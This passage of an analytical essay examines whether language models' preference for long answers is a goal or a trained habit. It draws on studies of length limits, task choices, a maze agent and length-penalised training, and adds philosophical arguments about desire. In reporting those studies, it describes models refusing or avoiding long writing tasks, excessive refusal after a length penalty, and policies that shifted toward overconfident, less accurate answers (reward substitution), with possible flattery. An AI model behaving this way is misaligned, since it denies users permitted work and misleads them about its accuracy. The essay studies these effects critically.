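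Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to disprove, since it can explain a high dash rate by Markdown in the training data and a low one by later training that suppressed dashes. Counting other punctuation that the instruction didn't mention, such as semicolons, would help test it. Freeburg suggests that semicolons don't persist in the same way, but the study counted only dashes and Markdown.

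Perhaps GPT-4.1 obeyed only in part because the prohibition subtracts a fixed amount from the dash's score wherever a dash could go. The rate would then fall by a constant factor and never quite reach zero. A fall from 8.20 to 3.86 corresponds to subtracting about 0.75. This would explain the remaining dashes without assuming that the model wants to use them. OpenAI's instruction against creature words may have had the same limitation.

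All of these rates come from small samples. The instruction against Markdown reduced GPT-4.1's dashes by 14% in the first experiment and 29% in the second, and DeepSeek V3's by 22% and 45%. But the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 90 dashes against two in the same number of words, is too large to be noise.

The comparison with a base model is much weaker. Llama 3.1 8B produced 4 dashes in 8,186 words before instruction training and none in 9,241 words afterwards, and its Markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency that later training can amplify or suppress. But 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words is near the bottom of the human range, so a model that only imitated human text would produce at least as many. Instruction training also reduced both features in this family, so the comparison can't show how other companies'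 training might have increased them.

### Limits on length

Word limits are easier to study because a program can check them. In 2024, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to that prompt without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of cases. The limits still shortened its answers, which averaged 187 words, compared with 277 on the ordinary benchmark.

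The researchers then added length limits to a set of ordinary preference pairs. If a limit fell between the lengths of the two answers, they marked the shorter one as preferred, even if the longer one had been preferred before. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters exceeded 65.8% of the limits after ordinary DPO, but only 7.1% after training that included the new pairs. Without a stated limit, its answers after the new training averaged 220 words, slightly more than the 211 after ordinary DPO. A model's usual answer length may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to shorten its answers.

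The latest models differ widely. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning from October, had models write briefs of no more than 3,000 words.

| Model | Average length | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 words | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 words | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 words | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 words | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 words | 39 of 50 |
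| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 words | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 words | 30 of 30 |

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs, which lowers its average. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so the instruction cut its length by about two thirds. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended up far over the limit, though it may also have shortened its briefs considerably. Its briefs averaged 4,922 words at low reasoning effort and 5,453 at high, so more reasoning didn't help.

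A strong habit of writing at length would produce an overshoot like Gemini 3.8 Flash's. But the model may also have misjudged how much it had written, or treated a complete plan as more important than the limit, in which case length would have been a means to completeness. The other models' results show that the limit was achievable, but not that Gemini could judge when it had reached 3,000 words.

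Other recent results show that current models can usually be concise when told how concise to be. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models with no word budget wrote image critiques three to seven times as long as people's. When they were given a range of 50 to 150 words, 80.1% of their critiques were within it. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B always complied, while three older models did so less than half the time. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that a request for brevity cut large models' median answer from 197 to 78 tokens but shortened small models' answers by only 15%.

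Borisov and colleagues likewise describe verbosity as a controllable part of a chatbot's behaviour, which developers could probably reduce with further training or with limits applied during use. If so, a chatbot that writes too much when nobody mentions length may just have a poor default length.

### Misses in both directions

In the study of image critiques, every critique that missed the requested length range was too long. We would expect this if the models had a preference for long answers for their own sake. We would also expect it if they were drifting back towards their usual length, because their critiques were far longer than the requested range when they were free to choose the length. Requests for very long or very precise answers can help tell these explanations apart.

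Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on 10,800 tasks with requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. For requests for an exact length, they used a score based on d, the difference between the actual and requested length as a share of the requested length:

- if the answer is too short: score = 100 · exp(5d)
- if the answer is too long: score = 100 · exp(−2d)

An answer that is 20% too long scores 67, and one that is 20% too short scores 37, because a reader can cut extra text more easily than add what is missing. Only three models averaged 60 or more, with OpenAI's o3-mini highest at 75.4. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40.

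Models tended to write too much when the target was short and too little when it was long. Even when asked for 8,192 words, which would suit a model disposed to write at length, they stopped early, refused or otherwise avoided the task in more than 10% of responses on average. Models also followed upper limits better than minimums. GPT-4o scored 97.0 when told to write at most a given number of words and 72.6 when told to write at least that many.

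Newer models also miss length targets when writing stories. *StoryScope* (2026) asked for more than 10,000 stories with an average target of 6,242 words. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 averaged only about half that. GPT-5.4 came within 10% of the target for only 9.6% of the stories, although its average of 6,651 words was close to the average target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% for 38.4%.

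These errors suggest a pull towards a usual length, which would make short answers longer and long ones shorter. Either a habit or a bare tendency could produce this pull. A general preference for length should not make stories too short, although a model might prefer to write more but be unable to sustain a story for 6,000 words.

Poor counting also contributes, so a model that misses a length target isn't necessarily defying it. When Zhang and colleagues had models report their own word counts, the models in their main examples underestimated the length of short answers that had run over and overestimated the length of long ones that had fallen short. GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, reported the requested number even when its answer was a very different length. When allowed to reason first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer, counted the words and revised it, but this helped only with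 short targets.

The wording of a length limit also matters more than one would expect if models only had to understand it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and their main analysis covered eleven models.

| Instruction, where N is the number of words | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
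| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

The last result comes from a second round, in which the plain instruction succeeded 49.2% of the time. Another 31.5% of answers were too short and 19.3% too long, so these models had no overall bias towards long answers. Changes other than negative wording also lowered success. In a test with nine models, moving the number to the end of an ordinary positive sentence lowered it from 54.9% to 36.7%.

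Zhan and colleagues gave models two versions of a length instruction, "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words". All five human annotators understood them to mean the same thing, but models met the second 12.2 percentage points less often. The gap was smaller when the researchers accepted anything from 8 to 12 words. Six models then succeeded 89.4% of the time with positive wording and 80.6% with "avoid" wording.

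An animal that has learned that its food pellets are bad should stop working for them, no matter how it learned this. A response that depends on the exact wording of an instruction looks more like one controlled by cues. But awkward wording also makes a task harder, so even a model disposed to comply could fail.

### Shorter tasks when the work is dull

Some researchers have let models choose what to write instead of instructing them. The following studies were not designed to test whether models prefer to write at length, so they provide only indirect evidence.

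In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. One task always had twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of work were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most choices ranged from 5 items against 10 up to 80 against 160, and each model made 30 choices at each size for each kind of work.

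A tedious item and a creative item can take different amounts of text, so Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and kind of task:

P(model picks the shorter task) = logistic(a + b · log₂ T)

T is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter task, including any reasoning, and a and b are fitted to the choices. The gap is the average of the tedious curve minus the average of the creative curve, both taken over the model's usual range of lengths. A positive gap means the model avoids extra work more when the work is tedious.

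Models usually chose the longer task more often when the tasks were creative than when they were tedious. This gap grew with general ability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative tasks more often.

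A model that wanted to produce as much text as possible would always pick the longer task, so these choices are evidence against a general wish for length, at least when the text is a list of converted temperatures. They do not rule out a narrower wish to write at length about interesting things. They also provide little evidence about a habit of giving users long answers, because choosing between two lists of items may not trigger that habit.

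Wang and colleagues argue that the models weren't just saving tokens, since they treated tedious and creative work differently at the same length. They find the preference surprising because companies want models that will do dull work. But every tedious item also has a right answer, so a list of 160 has many chances for error, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model whose answers were checked during training might have learned to avoid long lists for that reason. The preference could also come from human writing, in which people seldom volunteer for extra sorting. The study had no base models with which to check either possibility.

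### Questions that suit what models write anyway

In the same study, Wang and colleagues asked each model for 20 essays on any subject, in any format and style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers then had Llama write "leisure questions", casual questions that could have prompted such essays, and mixed 20 of them with 180 real questions from Quora.

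Each model went through 900 pairs of questions, choosing the one it preferred in each pair and answering it. Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often. The gap between a model's most and least popular categories was typically large enough that it would choose the first over the second 97% of the time.

This result could come from a taste for reflection, but a mere tendency to produce reflective text would also explain it. If a model produces contemplative text most readily, it may also be more likely to choose the letter, A or B, of a question that leads to such text. The comparison is also flawed because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. The models preferred well-written questions in general, so they may have responded to how the leisure questions were written as well as to their subjects.

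A model can have a strong disposition to choose an option without preferring its content. In a separate experiment with occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing an option were 257 times as high when that option came first. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and corrected for such biases, which therefore don't explain the average preferences.

More capable models tended to write longer free essays, with a correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.06), but ability had almost no relation to the length of their answers to the Quora questions. With only 20 models, the trend in the essays is uncertain. If it is real, capable models may have more to say when nobody sets them a task, or they may have learned in training that an open invitation calls for a long essay.

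### Preferred outcomes don't improve the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models are willing to work for what they want. They first had seven models choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the stated preferences were coherent.

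The models then entered writing competitions with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

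Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes had no detectable effect. Neither larger differences in preference nor allowing the models to reason in the essay task helped. By contrast, telling a model how important the competition was and urging it to do well produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. The models could therefore write better entries, and the judges could detect the improvement.

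In the study, urging a model to do well added an average of 17 words to essays, 14 to grant summaries and 66 to incident reports. Promising it a preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one added 0.3, 4.7 and 1.6 words. Judges tended to favour longer entries, so urging probably helped partly by making entries longer. Length can't explain all of the benefit, because urging also produced better translations 61.8% of the time, and the source text largely determines how long a translation is.

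The models wrote more when someone urged them to try hard, but hardly any more when the prize was something they had ranked highly. This counts against the idea that they add length as part of a plan to get what they want, because a model that wanted the prize and treated length as a way to impress judges should have written more when it had more to gain. A request for effort could be a cue for fuller writing, or a sign that this user would like it.

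Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not be taken as evidence of motivation. That conclusion may be too broad, since the models might not have believed that a fictional sponsor would save anyone. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by making models do the task they chose. A model that picked the longer list had to sort it, but this is a drawback only if the model is averse to sorting. Neither study offered a model the chance to write more as a prize, so a preference for length could exist without affecting any of these results.

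### A key that opened nothing

An experiment with an agent in a simple maze was closer to the original devaluation tests, because the experimenters made an object useless without telling the agent to leave it alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid, one square at a time, towards a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent collected the key it needed and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

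When the researchers removed the door, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest route to the goal, 75% went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

Some of these figures are less striking than they look. The agent picks up a key just by stepping on its square, so some pickups may have been accidental. In the maze without a door, 97.2% of moves were on a shortest route, so the 75% is calculated from the few remaining moves. The success rates differ by about four runs in a hundred. Still, the agent took the route with the key more often than the 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes.

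Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The model ignored the key in 83% of runs without a door, as one would expect if keys were a means to an end. The times it did pick up the key in these runs look more like responses to a cue, although a liking for keys would also explain them.

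Headings and lists could persist for a similar reason. They help readers find a step in long instructions, and a model may keep adding them to two-sentence replies, where they aren't needed. The maze can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows if GPT-OSS-20B was ever rewarded for collecting keys during training. A researcher could control the training history for formatting by rewarding a model for lists only on tasks where they help, then giving it tasks where they plainly don't.

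## What happens when length is penalised

Developers who want a model to give shorter answers by default usually train it with a reward that penalises length. Unlike an instruction to be brief, this training changes the model's weights. Answers do get shorter, but other features can change at the same time. Those changes don't necessarily mean that the model has found a new way to pursue an old goal.

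### Four corrections

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. By the tilting formula, this lowers a long answer's odds against a short one by a factor that depends only on the difference in length, so it treats padding and necessary explanation alike. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that proposes search queries, points out that an output may be short because the user's intent is obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under continued pressure to shorten its output, that model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to base its queries on the input. But a penalty can also help. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), final answers grew rapidly without a penalty while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, whereas with a penalty the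 two grew together.

Park and colleagues built the penalty into DPO. They subtracted α (alpha) times the length from the reward and repeated DPO's derivation, which gives

P(winner beats loser) = logistic(D + α · (winner's length − loser's length))

where D is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, as in ordinary DPO. The update on each pair is proportional to 1 − P. When training starts, D is 0, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, a pair whose winner is 50 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.38, and one whose winner is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from the pairs in which the shorter answer won.

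They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. On Anthropic's dialogue data, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. The results were less encouraging on summaries of Reddit posts, where the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% at the weakest KL penalty. Park and colleagues consider this drop insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues consider it significant.

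The length term also did not fully remove the correlation between the implicit reward and length. The implicit reward hardly depended on length for answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation for answers that the trained policies wrote, even in runs with the length term. Lamparth and colleagues put the range at 19% to 37% for 11 of the 12 penalised settings. Some of this correlation probably arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The terms are positive on average for text sampled from the policy, so longer answers tend to have a higher total.

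*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* drops the assumption that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its reward from an answer's length alone. The resulting curve rose almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. In the last stage, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. The small network refits the curve, while the reward model learns to pick the preferred answers and keep its scores uncorrelated with the curve.

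The researchers used the corrected reward model to label pairs for DPO and compared the resulting policies with the supervised fine-tuned model, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate:

| Reward used to label the pairs | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 254 tokens, 58.6% wins | 267 tokens, 57.4% wins |
| Fixed penalty per token | 227 tokens, 57.7% wins | 250 tokens, 57.8% wins |
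| Fitted curve | 174 tokens, 62.2% wins | 189 tokens, 59.5% wins |

The Qwen reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs in which the shorter one was. Both changes would be expected if the model had previously scored answers partly by length and then stopped doing so.

In verifiable-reward training, developers can penalise length only when the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the basic formula, 1 − γ · length for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ (gamma) is a small number. It warns that simply mixing such a penalty with the correctness reward often lowers performance. Arora and Zanette's version, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* sets out, compares each right answer with the other right answers to the same question:

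reward for a right answer = 1 − α · logistic((length − average length) / standard deviation)

With α at 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.90 and a right answer one standard deviation longer earns 0.85, whether the question typically takes 200 tokens or 5,000. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reverses the penalty on questions where longer reasoning is right more often. On those questions, a wrong answer at the length limit earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with almost no tokens.

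Training can be unstable even when only right answers are penalised for length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model that began at 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. With a bonus for short right answers, one run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, but another with the same reward and a different random seed collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. Three runs that also penalised the length of wrong answers ended between 61.8% and 66.2%, including one where that penalty was a thirtieth as strong as the bonus.

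Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As with the boxed answers, this division turns even a tiny penalty into a full-sized update when every answer in a group is wrong. The same can happen when every answer is right, which may explain the collapse of the second run. Three collapses in three runs are weaker evidence against penalising wrong answers than they appear. If runs without that penalty collapse half the time and adding it makes no difference, all three runs would still collapse one time in eight.

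### Shorter, surer and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects of a penalty per token. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1, scored the answers, and the full reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens/100

They did twelve training runs, with four random seeds at each of three strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the model only has to give a letter, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer and state how likely it is to be right.

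| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence higher on a right answer than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

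The fifth row is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% would mean its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At the highest penalty, the policies' stated confidence averaged 84%, while 41% of their answers were right. Training with λ = 0 left accuracy and stated confidence unchanged, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from training itself. The changes at λ = 4 are in the same direction but could be due to chance.

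When a penalty stops a policy from gaining reward through length, the policy can still gain it through confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution. Other researchers have found that reward models score answers higher when they state more confidence, and sometimes score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. Hedging also takes words, so a penalty on tokens further rewards the policy for dropping it.

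The loss of accuracy is better established than the substitution. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. At the highest penalty, the 95% interval for accuracy was 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence once the penalty was in place. They also didn't check whether the policies declined to answer more often, though they think this unlikely. A penalty that only made the model worse at recalling facts would produce much of the same table, and MMLU scores might not reflect the decline because picking a letter is easier than recalling a name. The experiment also used only one policy and one reward model.

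Flattery was another possible substitute. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the post, the replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore have favoured endorsement, but how often the policies gave in to objections shows no clear trend. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and others in which the problem that remained after a length penalty was excessive refusal, so the side effect may depend on the models involved.

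### Why a benchmark of fixed answers misses this

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which contains answers that somebody collected in advance. Such a check can't distinguish a real correction from a shifted bias, for the following reasons:

1. The benchmark shows how the reward model scores those particular answers. If it no longer favours the longer ones, the correction appears to have worked.
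2. During training, the reward model scores answers that the policy writes, and these depend on the starting model.
3. One starting model may pad its long answers about cacti with repetition. Another may use the extra words to explain when the usual advice fails.
4. Without a reward for length, the first model loses its repetition and improves. The second loses its caveats, so it becomes more confident and less accurate.
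5. The benchmark's answers are the same in both cases, and so is the reward model's score.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which length, confidence and quality follow bell curves and the reward adds all three with equal weight. Removing length from the reward changes the average of either of the other features by

change = −(the feature's covariance with length in the starting model's answers) / β

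The correction lowers quality if length and quality have positive covariance in the starting model, meaning that its longer answers tend to be better, and raises quality if the covariance is negative. The proof constructs four starting models to show that the same correction can make answers better or worse and, in either case, can shift confidence or leave it unchanged. Any score based on the fixed answers is identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes each answer's true quality, and no matter how many fixed answers are added.

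Developers have to optimise against the old and the corrected reward separately, then compare the quality and other features of the resulting answers. This comparison can rule out a shift only in the features they measure.

A length correction can appear to remove length bias when answers to different prompts are pooled, yet leave it in place among answers to the same prompt. The correction by Huang and others fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the finished scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the only ones that compete with each other, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one small Skywork model, the same-prompt correlation went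 from +0.09 to −0.23, a bias towards short answers larger than the original bias towards long ones. Win rates changed by at most two points in either direction. A rival correction did better on four of the five reward models, but Lamparth and Fein had helped develop it.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Twelve improved the trained policy, but their developers had not tracked enough other features to rule out a shift. For the remaining thirteen, nobody had isolated the method's effect on the policy's quality. The DPO length term is among the five and the fitted curve among the twelve. None of the 30 studies measured the confidence of the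 trained policy's answers. The methods may still work, and no study could track every feature that might shift.

### A substitute found by training

The policies trained with and without a length penalty are separate models that share a starting point. Under the penalty, more of the high-scoring answers were short and confident, so GRPO made such answers more probable. The word "substitution" is therefore misleading if it suggests that a trained model wanted something, found its usual route blocked and took another.

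When length is penalised, reinforcement learning can produce a substitute for it without any model seeking one. Similarly, a company that stops rewarding its sales staff for phone calls may find a few years later that they send more emails. Each employee may have changed tactics, or the company may have dismissed the callers and promoted people who already preferred email, and the totals would look the same either way. Reinforcement learning resembles the second case, at least in how it selects among answers.

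The shift from length to confidence also doesn't show that length was a goal in itself, because sounding confident would not serve that goal. Confidence replaced length as a source of reward, so if the change reflects any goal at all, that goal would be a high score, and length was a means to it.

To show that a model seeks substitutes for length, researchers could build on the notes-field experiment, which combines a 50-word limit with space that nobody will read. They would train a model with a length reward and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. Instead of a notes field, it would have a tool for opening an extra page, an action that training had never rewarded. A second model, trained from the same start without the length reward, would take the same test. The results might be:

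| | Extra words, no limit | Extra words, 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a length reward | 20 | 150 |
| Trained without it | 20 | 30 |

The limit adds 130 words for the first model and 10 for the second, so the length reward accounts for 120 of the first model's extra words. The tool matters because a model with a strong habit of continuing might carry on in the next available box, but opening a page is a different action, which that habit would not lead it to take.

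None of the studies described above ran this test. Freeburg's ban on Markdown comes closest, because the models were frozen and could still use em dashes, though most used fewer of them. But nobody outside the companies knows which rewards shaped those models, and there were no matching models trained without those rewards.

### Lost, suppressed or replaced

When a penalty shortens a model's answers, the model may have lost a goal or a habit, or it may have learned to write briefly while keeping the older disposition. The policy's probabilities can't be used to tell which of these happened. In the cactus example, the length bonus raised the long answer's probability from 27% to 73%. If a developer took that policy as the new starting model and trained it only with a penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens, the optimum would return to exactly 27%. A policy never trained with the bonus would have the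 same probabilities, although the two networks' weights could be very different.

In psychology, extinction is the fading of a response that no longer earns a reward. Unlike merely withholding a reward, a length penalty favours short answers, so it could create a new habit of stopping early. Extinguished responses in animals often return in a new setting or come back quickly with retraining, which suggests some of the original learning survives. The capitals that inoculation had suppressed in Qwen models also returned under certain system prompts.

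Lamparth and colleagues' experiment can't show extinction, because they applied the penalty from the first step. Even without the penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little new length to remove. The starting model had already been through Meta's training, which may have given it a preference for length, but nobody measured that. Lee and colleagues started with a model that already reasoned at length, and they did shorten its reasoning. In their collapsed runs, the outputs kept getting shorter even as accuracy fell, but the reward was driving this, so it doesn't show what the model would have given up for brevity.

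Retraining a penalised model on the old length reward could show whether any of its earlier learning survived the penalty. Researchers would compare it with a model that had never received a length reward but had the same distribution of answer lengths. Matching only the average length wouldn't be enough, because GRPO can reinforce long answers only if the model sometimes writes them. If the penalised model returned to long answers in 40 steps and the other needed 100, some of the earlier learning must have survived. Equal speeds would suggest either that the penalty had erased it or that what survived doesn't help with relearning.

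Fast relearning would still not show what had survived, because it could come from a suppressed habit, a goal the model had stopped acting on, or leftover weights that make long text easy to relearn. The researchers would have to run the test with the extra page before retraining, while answers were still short. A model that still had length as a goal might open the page even then, whereas one with only a suppressed habit would have no reason to.

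## Arguments for and against calling the preference an end

Without results from a test like the extra page, people have to argue from what trained models already do and from what it means to want something. They can reasonably argue that length is an end, that it is a habit, or that it is neither.

### The argument for an end

1. An agent that is disposed to bring something about, and not for the sake of anything further, wants it for its own sake.
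2. Trained models are disposed to produce long answers, even where the length makes the answers worse.
3. No further aim explains this.
4. So trained models want long answers for their own sake.

The first premise comes from the action-based theory of desire, which *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) calls the default position among philosophers. In its simplest form, the premise wrongly implies that people who stutter want to stutter for its own sake. Pineda-Oliva's refined version avoids this by requiring the disposition to depend on the agent's beliefs or perceptions about how to get what it wants.

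With that repair, the argument also needs a stronger second premise, that models are disposed to do whatever their information suggests would make an answer longer. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, some answers repeated one sentence up to the length limit, which is good evidence for the original premise but hardly any for the stronger one. The argument seems to work only if "disposed to bring about" has a more demanding sense in the first premise than in the second.

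Models also shorten their answers when asked, but this doesn't refute the second premise. As Pineda-Oliva points out, a desire can give way to a stronger one, and a model might want length but want to follow instructions more. But anyone who makes this argument still has to find a case where no stronger desire is involved and the model gets its extra length by an unusual route.

Some philosophers reject the first premise even after the repair. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about a radio being on. He might walk around a table to reach a radio, but it is odd to say that he wants it to be on. Pineda-Oliva defends the action-based theory against this case. Smithies argues for a pleasure-based theory in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. In the pure form of that theory, dispositions to act are neither necessary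 nor sufficient for desire, so no study of a model's output could show that the model wants length.

David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" helps to set this dispute aside. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, he uses it where a system's behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. A model could have a quasi-desire for length in the same sense. Behavioural tests can't establish more than a quasi-desire, but that would be enough to predict what the model will do.

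### The writer once paid by the word

A magazine writer was paid 40 pence a word for ten years and learned to make every point twice. She now has a salary, so the extra words earn her nothing, and her readers complain about them, but she still pads her articles.

Suppose her editor starts cutting 200 words from every article. If she doesn't notice, or is even relieved, the padding was a habit. If she starts handing in 200 more words, and moves them into the captions when the editor cuts those too, she seems to want long articles. Or she may pad her articles because she thinks readers trust a thorough treatment, and stop when a survey shows that they don't. Length was then a means, based on a false belief.

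Before the cuts, she would have handed in the same articles in all three cases. The simple form of the first premise implies that she has an intrinsic desire even if she never notices the cuts, but the refined form does not imply this.

A writer who pads out of habit still has to find different filler for an article about bees and an article about tax, and models do this as well. A defender of the argument might cite this flexibility, but it is only in the choice of words, and the writer could vary those without caring how long the article is. The captions are better evidence because she uses them only once her usual way of adding length has stopped working.

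Whether the preference counts as an end also depends on exactly what the model is supposed to want. Pineda-Oliva accepts, as many philosophers do, that a desire normally ends once the agent believes it has been satisfied. A desire for a 300-word answer would then end at 300 words, while a desire for the longest possible answer would last until something stopped the model. The second desire is hard to reconcile with LIFEBench, where models asked for 8,192 words tended to write too little. The first fits better, but it is hard to distinguish from having a usual length of 300 words.

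### Length as a mark of helpfulness

The third premise is the weakest. Longer answers often won comparisons because they contained more information, so a model may have learned to treat length as a sign of helpfulness. Length would then be a means to helping the reader, or part of what the model treats as helping.

Zhou and Ackerman found that urging models to try harder made their entries longer and better, which fits this reading. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the same work, reports that 88.1% of the 59 text features they tracked moved in the direction the judges preferred. The essays had rarer words and deeper arguments, and the incident reports proposed more concrete actions. This evidence doesn't prove the reading, since longer texts also have more room for good arguments.

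Longer reasoning often helps a model reach the right answer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of five models to make them reason for longer, which raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Shortening the reasoning generally lowered accuracy. A model that aimed only at right answers would therefore have a reason to write long reasoning.

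This doesn't explain why a chatbot adds a list of facts about Jupiter when someone asks for the largest planet, unless the model wrongly believes the list is helpful. A researcher could test for that belief by having the model compare its long answer with a one-word version. If it reliably judged the one-word version more helpful but still wrote the long one, a belief about helpfulness would probably not be the cause. That result still wouldn't show that the model treats length as an end, because a habit could also produce it.

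### The argument for a habit

1. An end shows itself when an agent finds new means to it or accepts costs for its sake.
2. There is no evidence that trained models do either for length.
3. Responses to trained cues explain the behaviour that researchers have observed.
4. So length is a habit.

Someone can have an end without showing it in these ways. A person who likes window seats may always have found one free, or may not care enough to ask a stranger to move. The first premise is therefore a sensible guide to what counts as evidence of an end, but it is too strong as a definition.

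The second premise has force only if researchers have looked. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that length is an end for a particular model. A good test might detect such an end 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. A negative result would then lower the probability to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

or 5%. If nobody runs the test, the probability stays at 20%.

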